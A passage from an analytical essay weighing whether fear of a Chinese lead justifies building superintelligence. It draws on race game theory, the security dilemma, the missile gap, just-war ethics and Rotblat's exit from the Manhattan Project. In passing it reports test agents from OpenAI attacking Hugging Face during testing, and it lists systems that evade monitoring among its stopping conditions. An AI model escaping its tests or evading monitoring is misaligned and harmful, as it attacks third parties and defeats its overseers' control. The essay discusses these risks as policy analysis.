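| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | *C* over 0.81 | *C* over 5.91 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | *C* over 0.76 | *C* over 2.16 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk, not 15% | *C* over 2.93 | *C* over 5.16 |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the 15 per cent risk. With a smaller risk, a catastrophe has to be worse before a mutual pause is stable. But the second threshold falls, because in the model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed by racing.

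Some features of the model fit its subject awkwardly. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, yet in their formulas one of the two states always wins. The "moratorium" is therefore a delay to make the technology safe, after which one state still gains supremacy, and a permanent ban is not an option. They also present their model as an advance on that of Armstrong and colleagues because it allows the harm of a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of victory. But *W* and *C* affect the thresholds only through the ratio *W*/(1 + *C*), which has the same effect as enmity in the older model. The Trust and Subversion worlds arise because each state must choose between a full pause and a race.

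Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of government safety institutes. This is the weakest part of the paper, because opinion polls don't measure a government's estimate of *C*, and most of the official steps date from 2023 and 2024, before Hegseth's memorandum put speed ahead of avoiding "imperfect alignment".

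The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A third, Dung, had already argued against racing. Their views are a reason to look harder at the paper's assumptions, such as the one that pausing removes all risk. They do not affect the algebra, which anyone can check. Two of the intermediate lines contain misprints, but the final formulas follow from the stated payoffs.

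### The same race with different assumptions

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division with a simpler model, which Roussel and colleagues cite. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of coming first, which is less than half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

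(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust dilemma (they call it a coordination game) if *c* is larger than the left side. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is 25 per cent, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. A shared cost of 1 would then leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a cost of 3 would make mutual restraint stable.

In this model, it is never rational to hold back while the rival accelerates, however large the loss *c*. Both countries suffer *c* as soon as one accelerates, so the other can't avoid it by holding back. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that only the winner's safety matters, so a careful state that wins prevents the catastrophe, and a high enough *C* justifies pausing alone. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether the first superintelligence could stop a badly built second one.

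Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the countries choose again each round until someone builds AGI. Cooperation is easier if both countries expect AGI to be far off and if careful development benefits them more than hurrying in the meantime. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival accelerates. The threat works only if the country can detect the rival's acceleration and enough time remains for the retaliation to harm the rival. Someone who expects AGI next year therefore has less reason to hope for cooperation than someone who expects it in twenty years, even if they agree about everything else.

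Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds by contrast that repeated play worsens the rivalry between the United States and China. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike also make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only once he adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

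Other models show more clearly how the choice of payoffs determines the outcome. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability and adds nothing to the payoff, so both states cut it to the minimum. The result is a prisoner's dilemma only because the states care about losing control just as a distant prospect, which the formula leaves out.

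*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which players always develop safely or always unsafely. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51.5 per cent. Between that level and about 92 per cent, both safe and unsafe play are equilibria, and above 92 per cent only safe play is. In the philosophy teacher's post, the change comes at 10 per cent. The results are consistent because a player in this game loses only its winnings in a disaster, while in the post a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

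Such models can therefore show what follows from a set of payoffs, and they can expose bad inferences, such as the argument that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma because losing would be terrible. But they cannot determine the payoffs. Nobody has measured *C*, and Δ and σ have no units, so even an exact figure for how many months China is behind would not show which of the four worlds applies.

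Most of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a moratorium harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually raised the risk. A pause between Washington and Beijing could fail because of a third country or a company that neither controls.

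The choice between racing and pausing is also too simple, since Amodei, for example, wants companies to slow down without stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models his proposal with two firms that can choose any speed from zero to the maximum at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Faster safety research, greater danger from outpacing it and more patient firms all favour a slower pace. But permanent racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Given that result, better safety research alone might not end a race, and the firms would still need a reason to expect each other to slow down.

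## Does the argument create the race it describes?

In several of the models above, each side would hold back if it expected the other to. A state that builds for protection can then frighten its rival into the race it feared, in which case premise 5 fails. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives an example of how easily planners overlook this. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only Britain built one, that Russia would gain an offensive advantage if only Russia did, and that the two would cancel out at some expense if both did. He therefore favoured building. He never mentioned the case in which neither country built, and he considered the same kind of railway defensive if Britain had it but offensive if Russia did.

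### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis explained how the security dilemma can lead to an arms race between two states that only want to keep what they have. The first to arm assumes its rival knows that the weapons are for protection. When the rival arms too, the first state concludes that only an aggressor would respond like that, and it buys more weapons. Scholars call this the spiral model, a term that *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits to Jervis. US secretary of state Dean Acheson reasoned like the first state in 1949, when he told the Senate that any nation claiming to be the target of the new NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

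The deterrence model assumes a rival that does want to expand, and that sees restraint as weakness and asks for more. Jervis thought Britain faced such a rival in the 1930s. British leaders assumed Hitler had limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, and their policy "helped destroy Europe".

The spiral model and the deterrence model can both explain why a rival is arming. A Chinese crash programme for superintelligence would look much the same from Washington whether fear or ambition was behind it, but Washington should respond with reassurance if the spiral model is right and with strength if the deterrence model is right.

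How long a state can safely wait to learn a rival's intentions depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Jervis recalls that in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. People who expect a lead in AI to be decisive are in the same position as the supporters. Their belief makes a spiral more likely even if it is false, because they think there is no time to find out what the rival wants.

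### Can a rival recognise a defensive AI?

According to Jervis, the strength of the security dilemma depends mainly on two variables. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, two rivals can both be fairly safe. If attack is easier, even a peaceful state may want to strike first. Leaders' beliefs about which is easier matter as much as the truth. Before 1914 most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, and they armed and mobilised accordingly, but once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage.

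The other variable is whether a rival can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a state that builds only forts shows that it is not planning an attack. Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones | Doubly dangerous, because peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe |
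| Rivals can tell them apart | Aggression may succeed, but preparing for it gives warning | Doubly stable |

General-purpose AI does badly on the second variable. A model that finds flaws in Firefox so that Mozilla can fix them could find the same flaws for a spy. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which of these its computers are doing, and the operator can switch between them with a new instruction. An army that wants to attack usually has to spend months acquiring suitable weapons, which gives its neighbours some warning, but an operator could switch an AI to attack with possibly no warning at all.

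It is less clear whether AI favours attack. The Mythos release suggests that defence works well where a company can quickly fix its own code, and less well where fixes depend on a few volunteers.

A nuclear power can threaten its rivals by protecting itself. Each is deterred from attacking because it cannot shield its cities from retaliation. A system that could shoot down every incoming missile, or find every enemy submarine, would free its owner from that restraint. Jervis writes that in this setting "offensive weapons are those that provide defense". An American superintelligence that made the United States invulnerable would therefore look like a powerful offensive weapon to China, even if its builders did not intend to attack anyone.

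Narrower systems are more like forts. A guardrail that blocks dangerous commands on a hospital's server threatens nobody abroad, and neither does a monitor that can only shut down its owner's agents. Premise 5 is fairly easy to defend for systems like these. It becomes harder to defend as systems become more general and autonomous, like those the defensive-necessity argument is supposed to justify.

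### Three risks of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, joined by Matthew Rendall, apply the security dilemma to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a race between the United States and China would carry three risks: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of the AI.

The obvious risk of losing is a problem for anyone who wants to race for safety's sake, because at most one side can win. If China is not yet trying to build superintelligence first and American policy leads it to try, the United States will have created a competitor that might win.

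Their argument about war depends largely on what governments cannot know. They can count missiles, but AI is hard to count and tests of it are imprecise, so both sides could enter a conflict expecting to win. One side might not know that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a country would attack before it fell permanently behind, since its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion in the leading country's laboratories would weaken both reasons. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a race would also make a crisis there more dangerous.

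They cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. They also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would not attack while America pulled ahead, and that America could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable consequences.

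Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race nor any public sign, in what China says or does, that it is trying to get there first. They add that Washington has not raced consistently either, because it has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But they think China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold.

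Premise 5 depends on that last step, which has the least support. The source cited for it is an essay in the magazine Palladium, not a Chinese document or official. The step is a reasonable prediction from theory and earlier arms races. The plans of Alibaba and Z.ai do not refute the judgement about China, since a company's ambitions are not a government's, but they would make it easier for Beijing to change course.

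### The missile gap

The best-documented case of an American overestimate is the "missile gap". In December 1957, soon after the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, at most a twentieth of the first estimate, and later lowered that figure further, according to an internal history in CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970).

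The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests and very little about production or deployment. They decided that the lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none. They then estimated what the Soviet Union could build and would presumably want. A draft briefing note from February 1961 describes the evidence as "fragmentary and equivocal" and says the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but the weapon seemed too important for that.

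The Air Force often gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the CIA's director, and the Army often gave lower ones. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, later said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread the data in good faith. He may be right, though the Air Force also stood to receive many of the missiles that America would build in response. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the error more likely by talking up the competition in public and in private.

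Better intelligence eventually settled the matter. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in August 1960, but definitive proof that Siberia was not full of missiles came only in late 1961, as Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*. A CIA (1975) essay credits spies and intercepted communications as well as photography.

By then the American build-up was under way. In March 1961 President Kennedy had asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles faster. By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). Most of these missiles entered service after the estimate was corrected in 1961, so the original mistake cannot explain all of them. The United States was still planning for the worst in 1967,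 when McNamara said in the same speech that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case".

It is harder to show that the American build-up caused the Soviet one. The CIA concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their first missiles and press on with a better second generation. That was before Kennedy's increases, so at least part of the later Soviet build-up would have happened anyway. Jervis himself came to argue that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War, as Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. The missile gap is therefore strong evidence that a frightened state can badly overestimate its rival, but weaker evidence that building for defence creates the threat.

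Anyone worried about a secret Chinese project today can reason as the analysts did in 1957, because a lack of evidence does not prove there is no project. Outsiders have one advantage over those analysts, because they can test the models that Chinese companies release. They cannot test unreleased models or see what the leadership has decided.

### How China has reacted

China had its own reasons to develop AI before American officials began talking about a race, so Chinese progress after an American decision does not prove that the decision caused it. A reaction to the decision should at least begin after it and aim at the same capability.

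Beijing's pressure on Chinese companies to match Mythos passes that test. China would probably have wanted such a tool eventually, but the American release appears to have made getting one urgent. Beijing was reacting to what the model could do, so more careful American rhetoric might have changed little.

The evidence on chips is mixed. US export controls cannot have created China's goal of making more of its own chips. China set that goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, years before the United States began restricting its access to the most advanced AI chips in 2022. But the controls do give companies like Alibaba, which is designing its own chips, a stronger reason to do so. They also slow Chinese developers down in the meantime, so they could increase China's wish to compete while reducing its ability to.

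Chinese reactions to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 show how suspicious the two sides have become. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), written for the state-run Global Times, collects comments from Chinese experts. They saw little difference between American executives who wanted to slow down and American officials who refused to, because they thought both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, did not believe that any company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said that Americans expect other countries to treat the US as the US would treat them.

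Global Times chooses whom it quotes, and none of these experts said that China should speed up in response. The article is evidence of mistrust, but little evidence of what Chinese planners are doing. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei called for a slowdown in the same essay in which he asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models. A Chinese reader could reasonably see this as a proposal to preserve the American lead at lower risk to Americans.

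A large American lead could provoke conflict, which would be worse than a race. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. He points out that Beijing could see "a closing window" in a lead that Washington regards as a safety margin. Nothing China has done so far confirms this scenario.

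### Adding the reaction to the sum

The earlier comparison of risks treated *q*, the chance that the threat comes, as the same whether or not the builder goes ahead. If building changes how a rival behaves, there are two values to compare. Let *q₀* be the chance of the threat if the builder holds back, and *q₁* the chance if it builds. To keep the sum simple, suppose that safer defences remove none of the harm. Building then pays only if

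*p · L + q₁ · D · (1 − r) < q₀ · D*

The left side is the expected loss from building, and the right side is the expected loss from holding back.

Suppose the builder has a 3 per cent chance of losing control (*p* = 0.03), the threat has a 30 per cent chance of occurring whether or not the builder goes ahead, *D* is half of *L*, and the defence removes 40 per cent of the harm (*r* = 0.4). The expected harm from holding back is 0.3 × 0.5*L*, or 0.15*L*. The expected harm from building is 0.03*L* from losing control plus 0.09*L* from the harm the defence doesn't remove, or 0.12*L* in total. Building has the lower expected harm, so the builder should go ahead.

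Suppose that building frightens the rival, so that *q₁* rises to 0.5. The expected loss from building is then 0.03*L* + 0.15*L*, or 0.18*L*, and the builder would have been safer doing nothing. The two options have the same expected loss at *q₁* = 0.4, so a rise of 10 percentage points cancels the benefit of building.

| Case | Building pays only if *q₁* stays below |
|---|---|
| Starting example | 40% |
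| The builder cannot lose control (*p* = 0) | 50% |
| The builder is less careful (*p* = 0.05) | 33% |
| The defence works better (*r* = 0.6) | 60% |
| The defence works less well (*r* = 0.2) | 30% |
| Holding back invites aggression (*q₀* = 0.5) | 73% |

Even a builder with perfect control over its AI can make itself less safe by building. When *r* is 0.2, the two options are equal before any reaction, so any increase in the threat makes building the worse option.

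The last row applies the deterrence model, in which restraint encourages the rival, so *q₀* is higher and the case for building is much stronger. This model predicts that *q₀* is greater than *q₁*, while the spiral model predicts the reverse. Nobody has measured either number for AI. Anyone who uses the same value for both assumes premise 5 without arguing for it.

In the rogue-agent version of the argument, building autonomous AI can make an attack more likely even if it frightens no one, as the July attack by OpenAI's own test agents showed. Someone could also steal a defensive model, or a competitor could train a less careful copy on its answers. Because each new defensive system might escape or leak, the case against premise 5 does not depend here on guessing what the Chinese government thinks.

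### Would companies race anyway?

A defender of premise 5 can reply that commerce would drive AI development even if no government felt threatened. If the United States and China settled all their differences, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Z.ai would still compete for customers. Rendall and colleagues accept that market competition can also lead developers to loosen restraints. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. OpenAI's hurried testing before the July attack also fits this reply.

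Talk of a race with China did not create the competition between AI companies, as the reply says, but it gives the US government a reason not to slow the companies under its jurisdiction. In September 2026, Qi reports, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the US could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. If Congress accepts that reasoning, fear of China will keep it from slowing the competition at home. American companies will then produce stronger models sooner, and Beijing will have more models like Mythos to respond to.

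A prophecy is self-fulfilling in the strict sense if it is false at first and comes true because people believe it. Showing this for superintelligence would require evidence that Beijing had begun a state race to build it and had done so because of American behaviour. The public evidence does not establish even the first point. It better supports the weaker claim that American building has sped up at least one Chinese effort and that American talk of staying ahead makes offers of restraint harder for China to believe. Premise 5 is therefore not a safe assumption, though the evidence does not show how large the effect is.

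## When can self-defence justify building something dangerous?

Building autonomous AI would put other people at risk even if it made the builder safer, so the defensive-necessity argument needs a moral justification as well as a strategic one. Politicians often appeal to necessity. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Seth Lazar (2012) cites a newspaper survey of Republican presidential candidates about measures such as targeted killing, indefinite detention and torture. Every candidate who was willing to authorise these measures gave necessity as a central reason.

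Philosophers use the word more strictly. Lazar lists four conditions on which they generally agree for justified self-defence:

- The defender faces an unjustified threat.
- There is some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the attacker's.
- The force is proportionate, meaning that the threat is serious enough to justify that much harm.
- The force is necessary to avert the threat.

Many accounts add that the threat must be imminent. Philosophers developed these conditions for acts like shooting an attacker, but Lazar defines necessity in terms of the harm an act risks. The conditions therefore still apply to building superintelligence if building it is dangerous in itself, even though the state that builds it may never harm anyone. Someone who fears burglars can fit a stronger lock years in advance, but he can't store dynamite in a block of flats, because it would endanger his neighbours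 from the day it arrived.

Self-defence requires an unjustified threat. A rogue AI that attacks people is clearly one, but a rival state is a harder case. If fear of China entitles the United States to build superintelligence, fear of the United States would seem to entitle China to do the same, and then China's programme is not an unjustified threat. To avoid this symmetry, an American who makes this argument has to identify something China would do with the system, such as coercing its neighbours, and give evidence for it.

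### Necessity as a comparison of risks

Lazar judges whether a more harmful defence is necessary by asking whether its extra protection justifies the extra harm it risks. Suppose a woman is trying to kill a man, who can either disarm her, breaking her rib, or shoot her dead. Disarming her has a 50 per cent chance of success and shooting her has a 90 per cent chance. On a simpler view, harm is necessary if nothing less harmful could stop the threat, so he would have to try to disarm her, since that might work. Lazar rejects this view because some defences work better than others. But if disarming her worked 85 per cent of the time, it would seem wrong to kill her for an extra 5 percentage points.

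Whether self-defence justifies building a superintelligent defender depends on whether the protection it adds beyond safer measures is worth the added danger of losing control of it. A state might also keep the ability to build the system without building it, which would be another less harmful option if that worked.

Lazar judges necessity by the evidence a reasonable person in the defender's position would have. Someone who shoots an attacker can meet the condition even if pressing a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them, as long as he couldn't have known about the button. A government with good evidence of a Chinese crash programme could also be justified in responding, even if the programme turned out not to exist. But a government with several years to act can look for alternatives that a man with only seconds would miss. It also has to consider warnings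 about its own project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that many leading experts, including many with no ties to industry, have signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction.

Streetwise Ethics' *When war isn't self-defense* objects that philosophers who apply the rules of personal self-defence to states often set standards that would forbid nearly all wars. The objection is aimed mainly at theories that judge an act by all the facts, including those nobody knew. Lazar's standard is easier to meet because it requires only a reasonable judgement based on the available evidence.

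### People who never agreed to the risk

Lazar gives less weight to harming an attacker than to harming a bystander. This makes self-defence easier to justify when only the attacker is likely to suffer. If an American superintelligence escaped control, however, nearly all its victims would be people who had threatened nobody, including Chinese civilians, Kenyans and Americans. The earlier comparison of risks counted only the builder's own losses, so a project could pass it and still be wrong.

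Kenyans would share the risk, but unlike Americans, they cannot vote for the government that accepts it. In the rogue-agent version of the argument, an advocate can fairly reply that a system that stopped a rogue AI would protect Kenyans too, so they might reasonably accept a very small risk in return. In the rival-state version, it is much less clear that Kenyans would gain enough from American rather than Chinese superiority to accept any risk of extinction.

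Proportionality is difficult to assess because the harm could be permanent. After most mistaken acts of self-defence, someone can compensate the victims and change the rules, but nobody could do that after human extinction. The possibility of permanent harm is a reason to prefer a reversible choice, even if it is somewhat less effective. Advocates of building the AI can reply that subjection to a rival would be permanent too. This reply depends on the rival's lead being decisive and lasting, so doubts about decisive advantage weaken the moral case for building as well as the strategic one.

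### Does the threat have to be imminent?

Michael Walzer, whom Lazar (2017) calls the most prominent contemporary just war theorist, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, the enemy is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt met this test. He rejected preventive war, in which a state attacks because a rival's growing power might become dangerous.

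The public evidence about China falls well short of Walzer's test for striking first. But building a system is not an attack, and nobody expects a country to wait for an invasion before raising an army. Someone who favours building superintelligence can argue that development takes years, so a state that waits until its rival is about to use a superintelligence has already lost. Suppose a kidnapper plans to kill a hostage next week, and the hostage can escape only by injuring a guard tonight. It would be absurd to make the hostage wait until the kidnapper is about to shoot.

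The hostage example shows that a distant threat can sometimes justify acting now. The hostage is justified because tonight is his last chance and he knows what the kidnapper intends. An advocate of building now would need to show that waiting would leave too little time to build a defence. If the United States could spend another year learning about China's plans and still build a defence in time, building today would not be necessary.

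Some advocates rely on an argument closer to Walzer's "supreme emergency". He argued that a political community may break even the rule against killing civilians if the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, like a Nazi victory. He thought this could excuse the bombing of German cities while Britain had no other way to fight back, but not the bombing after the danger of defeat had passed, which killed most of the German civilians who died in the raids.

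Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins at AI describes an extraordinary danger but does not show that it is close. A rogue superintelligence that was already spreading would meet both of Walzer's conditions, and would excuse building even the most dangerous kind of defence, another superintelligence. But by then there would probably be no time to build one.

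Walzer's own view of nuclear weapons gives supporters of defensive superintelligence a better precedent. He thought nuclear deterrence had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, and he reluctantly accepted threats against cities because he saw no practical alternative. Supporters could make the same argument about AI. The comparison is weaker if the AI might act without orders, because leaders can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them.

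### Preparing without frightening others

In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) start from the view that states may prepare for war to protect people's basic rights. They think this can justify developing weapons that use AI in targeting, but only if the state tests the weapons rigorously before deploying them and develops them in a way that makes a security dilemma less likely.

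The testing has to compare the system with people and other alternatives to AI. Regan and Davidovic also favour gradual deployment, with a system getting more unsupervised tasks as it proves reliable, much as a junior doctor does. To avoid alarming rivals, they recommend that states stop claiming a decisive advantage or declaring an "AI arms race", and that they consider sharing information about how to shut systems down safely. They accept that such information could help an adversary build more effective weapons. Hegseth's January memorandum does badly on both obligations, since it declares an arms race and lists testing among the things that slow the department down.

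These obligations concern weapons and don't transfer neatly to superintelligence. A rule requiring testing before deployment makes sense only if testing is fairly safe, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a system might escape while its builders are examining it, they would have to make the safety case before the next step in training. Milder language would also do little to reassure China about a system that could disable Chinese nuclear weapons.

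### "If I do not build it, someone else will"

A builder can try to avoid the conditions of self-defence altogether by claiming that the dangerous system will exist anyway, so building it adds nothing to the danger. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December.

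In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who uses the same reasoning to justify taking a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did not develop them, but he is right that another scientist would take the job if he refused. Glover thinks this argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, although it could also excuse a hired killer.

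Glover rejects judging the scientist's choice by asking what would happen if everybody did the same, because that test can ignore how other people will really behave. Using this test, a country in a nuclear stand-off might conclude that it should disarm, since the world would be better if every country did. Its rivals might then destroy it. Advocates of building AI make a similar point when they say that only careful countries would stop building it.

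Another reply is that some acts are wrong even if someone else would do them anyway. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* points out that a repressive regime can nearly always replace a torturer, and that this doesn't make torture permissible. Glover discusses a milder principle, taken from Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. He worries that it lets people avoid guilt while others suffer for it. In Bernard Williams's example, a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and soldiers will kill all twenty if he refuses. Glover thinks refusing would be a mistake, even if it came from an admirable reluctance to kill.

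Glover puts more weight on side effects. If the scientist refuses, he can do useful research instead, and a refusal on principle may make weapons work less respectable among his colleagues. Such effects can spiral, as when each person who sells a currency makes others more likely to sell. Small effects also count. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits have taken everyone's lunch. A set of class notes from Pomona College, *Making No Difference* (2019), records a student's objection that one person's share of a harm may be too small to make the act wrong. This is a reasonable worry about air pollution, but there are only a few leading AI companies, so each company's share could be large.

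Glover concedes that side effects will not always settle the matter. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do no extra harm by taking the job. An AI engineer whose employer could replace her within a week may be in a similar position.

A company or state that starts a new AI programme usually isn't. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, and if Glover's scientist takes it, nobody else does. An AI race has no fixed number of places. A new entrant can change the outcome in at least three ways:

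- **Speed.** Suppose a rival working alone would finish in 2034, but competition makes both sides finish in 2031. The new entrant can truthfully say that someone else would have built the system, but it has still removed three years that researchers could have spent on safety.
- **The number of builders.** OpenAI did not replace Google, and Anthropic did not replace either of them. Each company added another set of systems that could escape or leak.
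- **Norms.** When a respected builder goes ahead, it becomes harder for others to refuse. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses companies that might mistreat digital copies of human minds to stay competitive. If every company accepts that excuse, together they create the competition they fear.

A better version of the argument says that a careful builder will do the work less harmfully than whoever would otherwise do it. Christensen, in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, examines a similar defence of British arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. British politicians said they used the influence they gained from the sales to make the Saudi campaign less brutal. Christensen considers that, without Britain, another country might have supplied the weapons and gained the same influence, the Saudis might have fought on with nobody to restrain them, or they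 might have been less able to fight. He accepts that substitution could be justified in some cases, but concludes that Britain has not plausibly achieved enough good to offset the harm.

A careful AI company has to make the same comparison, and Christensen's distinction between complete and partial substitution shows why it is difficult. Britain might completely replace another arms supplier, because a buyer needs a limited number of aircraft. A careful AI company rarely forces a careless one to close, so its justification for building AI depends mostly on making other companies safer.

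### Rotblat and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of scientists building a terrible weapon because they feared someone else would have it first. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat describes his part in the project in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never expected the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany.

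In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. He had already begun to think Germany was unlikely to build a bomb first, since it was taking America so long. But he stayed, he explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, and he asked to leave.

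Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat reports that some of those who stayed wanted to see whether the theory worked. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He says most were content to let others decide how to use their work. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

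By Lazar's standard, it could have been reasonable to start the Manhattan Project, because the scientists had good grounds to fear a German bomb and no way to rule it out. Once the evidence no longer supported that fear, continuing the project needed a new justification, and ending the war with Japan was at least a possible one.

The Allies set up an intelligence mission, Alsos, to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In November 1944, Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far behind, but nobody had agreed beforehand that such a finding would stop the Allies' own work.

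### What should stop an AI programme?

AI companies have published promises to pause, but these concern the safety of their own models or the behaviour of competitors. They do not commit a company to stop if the threat from China turns out to be small. Those who justify a programme as self-defence should say in advance what evidence would remove each part of that justification.

| Reason for building | Evidence that should stop the programme | Main difficulty |
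|---|---|---|
| A rival is building superintelligence | The rival has no such programme, or has stopped and let others check | A hidden programme is hard to rule out |
| Nothing safer would work | A safer defence does nearly as well in realistic tests | The builder may be a biased judge |
| The builder can control the system | The system evades monitoring, and its developers cannot explain and fix the failure | There will be pressure to declare the problem fixed |
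| A rogue AI may appear one day | No single discovery would be enough, so permission to build should expire unless someone renews it | The threat never clearly ends |

A stopping condition that demands certainty will never take effect, since a rival could always have a secret laboratory or find a shortcut. The programme should therefore set a standard of proof before it begins. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that those who want to build AGI should have to show that its risks are manageable, rather than opponents having to show that they aren't. An advocate could object that this burden leaves a country exposed while the debate continues, and that a rival might hide its programme to trigger the stopping condition. Pausing the programme first, while keeping its staff and equipment together, would reduce that danger.

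Someone also needs the power to enforce the condition. Rotblat could resign, but the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell his colleagues why. An AI programme would need an outside body that sees the intelligence about rivals, hears from staff and can stop the work. If the Manhattan Project had needed such a body's approval every six months, Groves would have had to make a new case for the bomb after Strasbourg, and the body could have rejected it.

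## Can a state stay able to build such AI without deploying it?

Mehta and Whitlark count 31 countries that have had the technology to build nuclear weapons at some time, but only ten have ever built one. If the same were possible with autonomous AI, a state could prepare everything it needed for a defensive system and leave the final steps undone unless a threat appeared. Premise 6, that no safer alternative would do, would then be much harder to defend.

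### Nuclear latency and Japan

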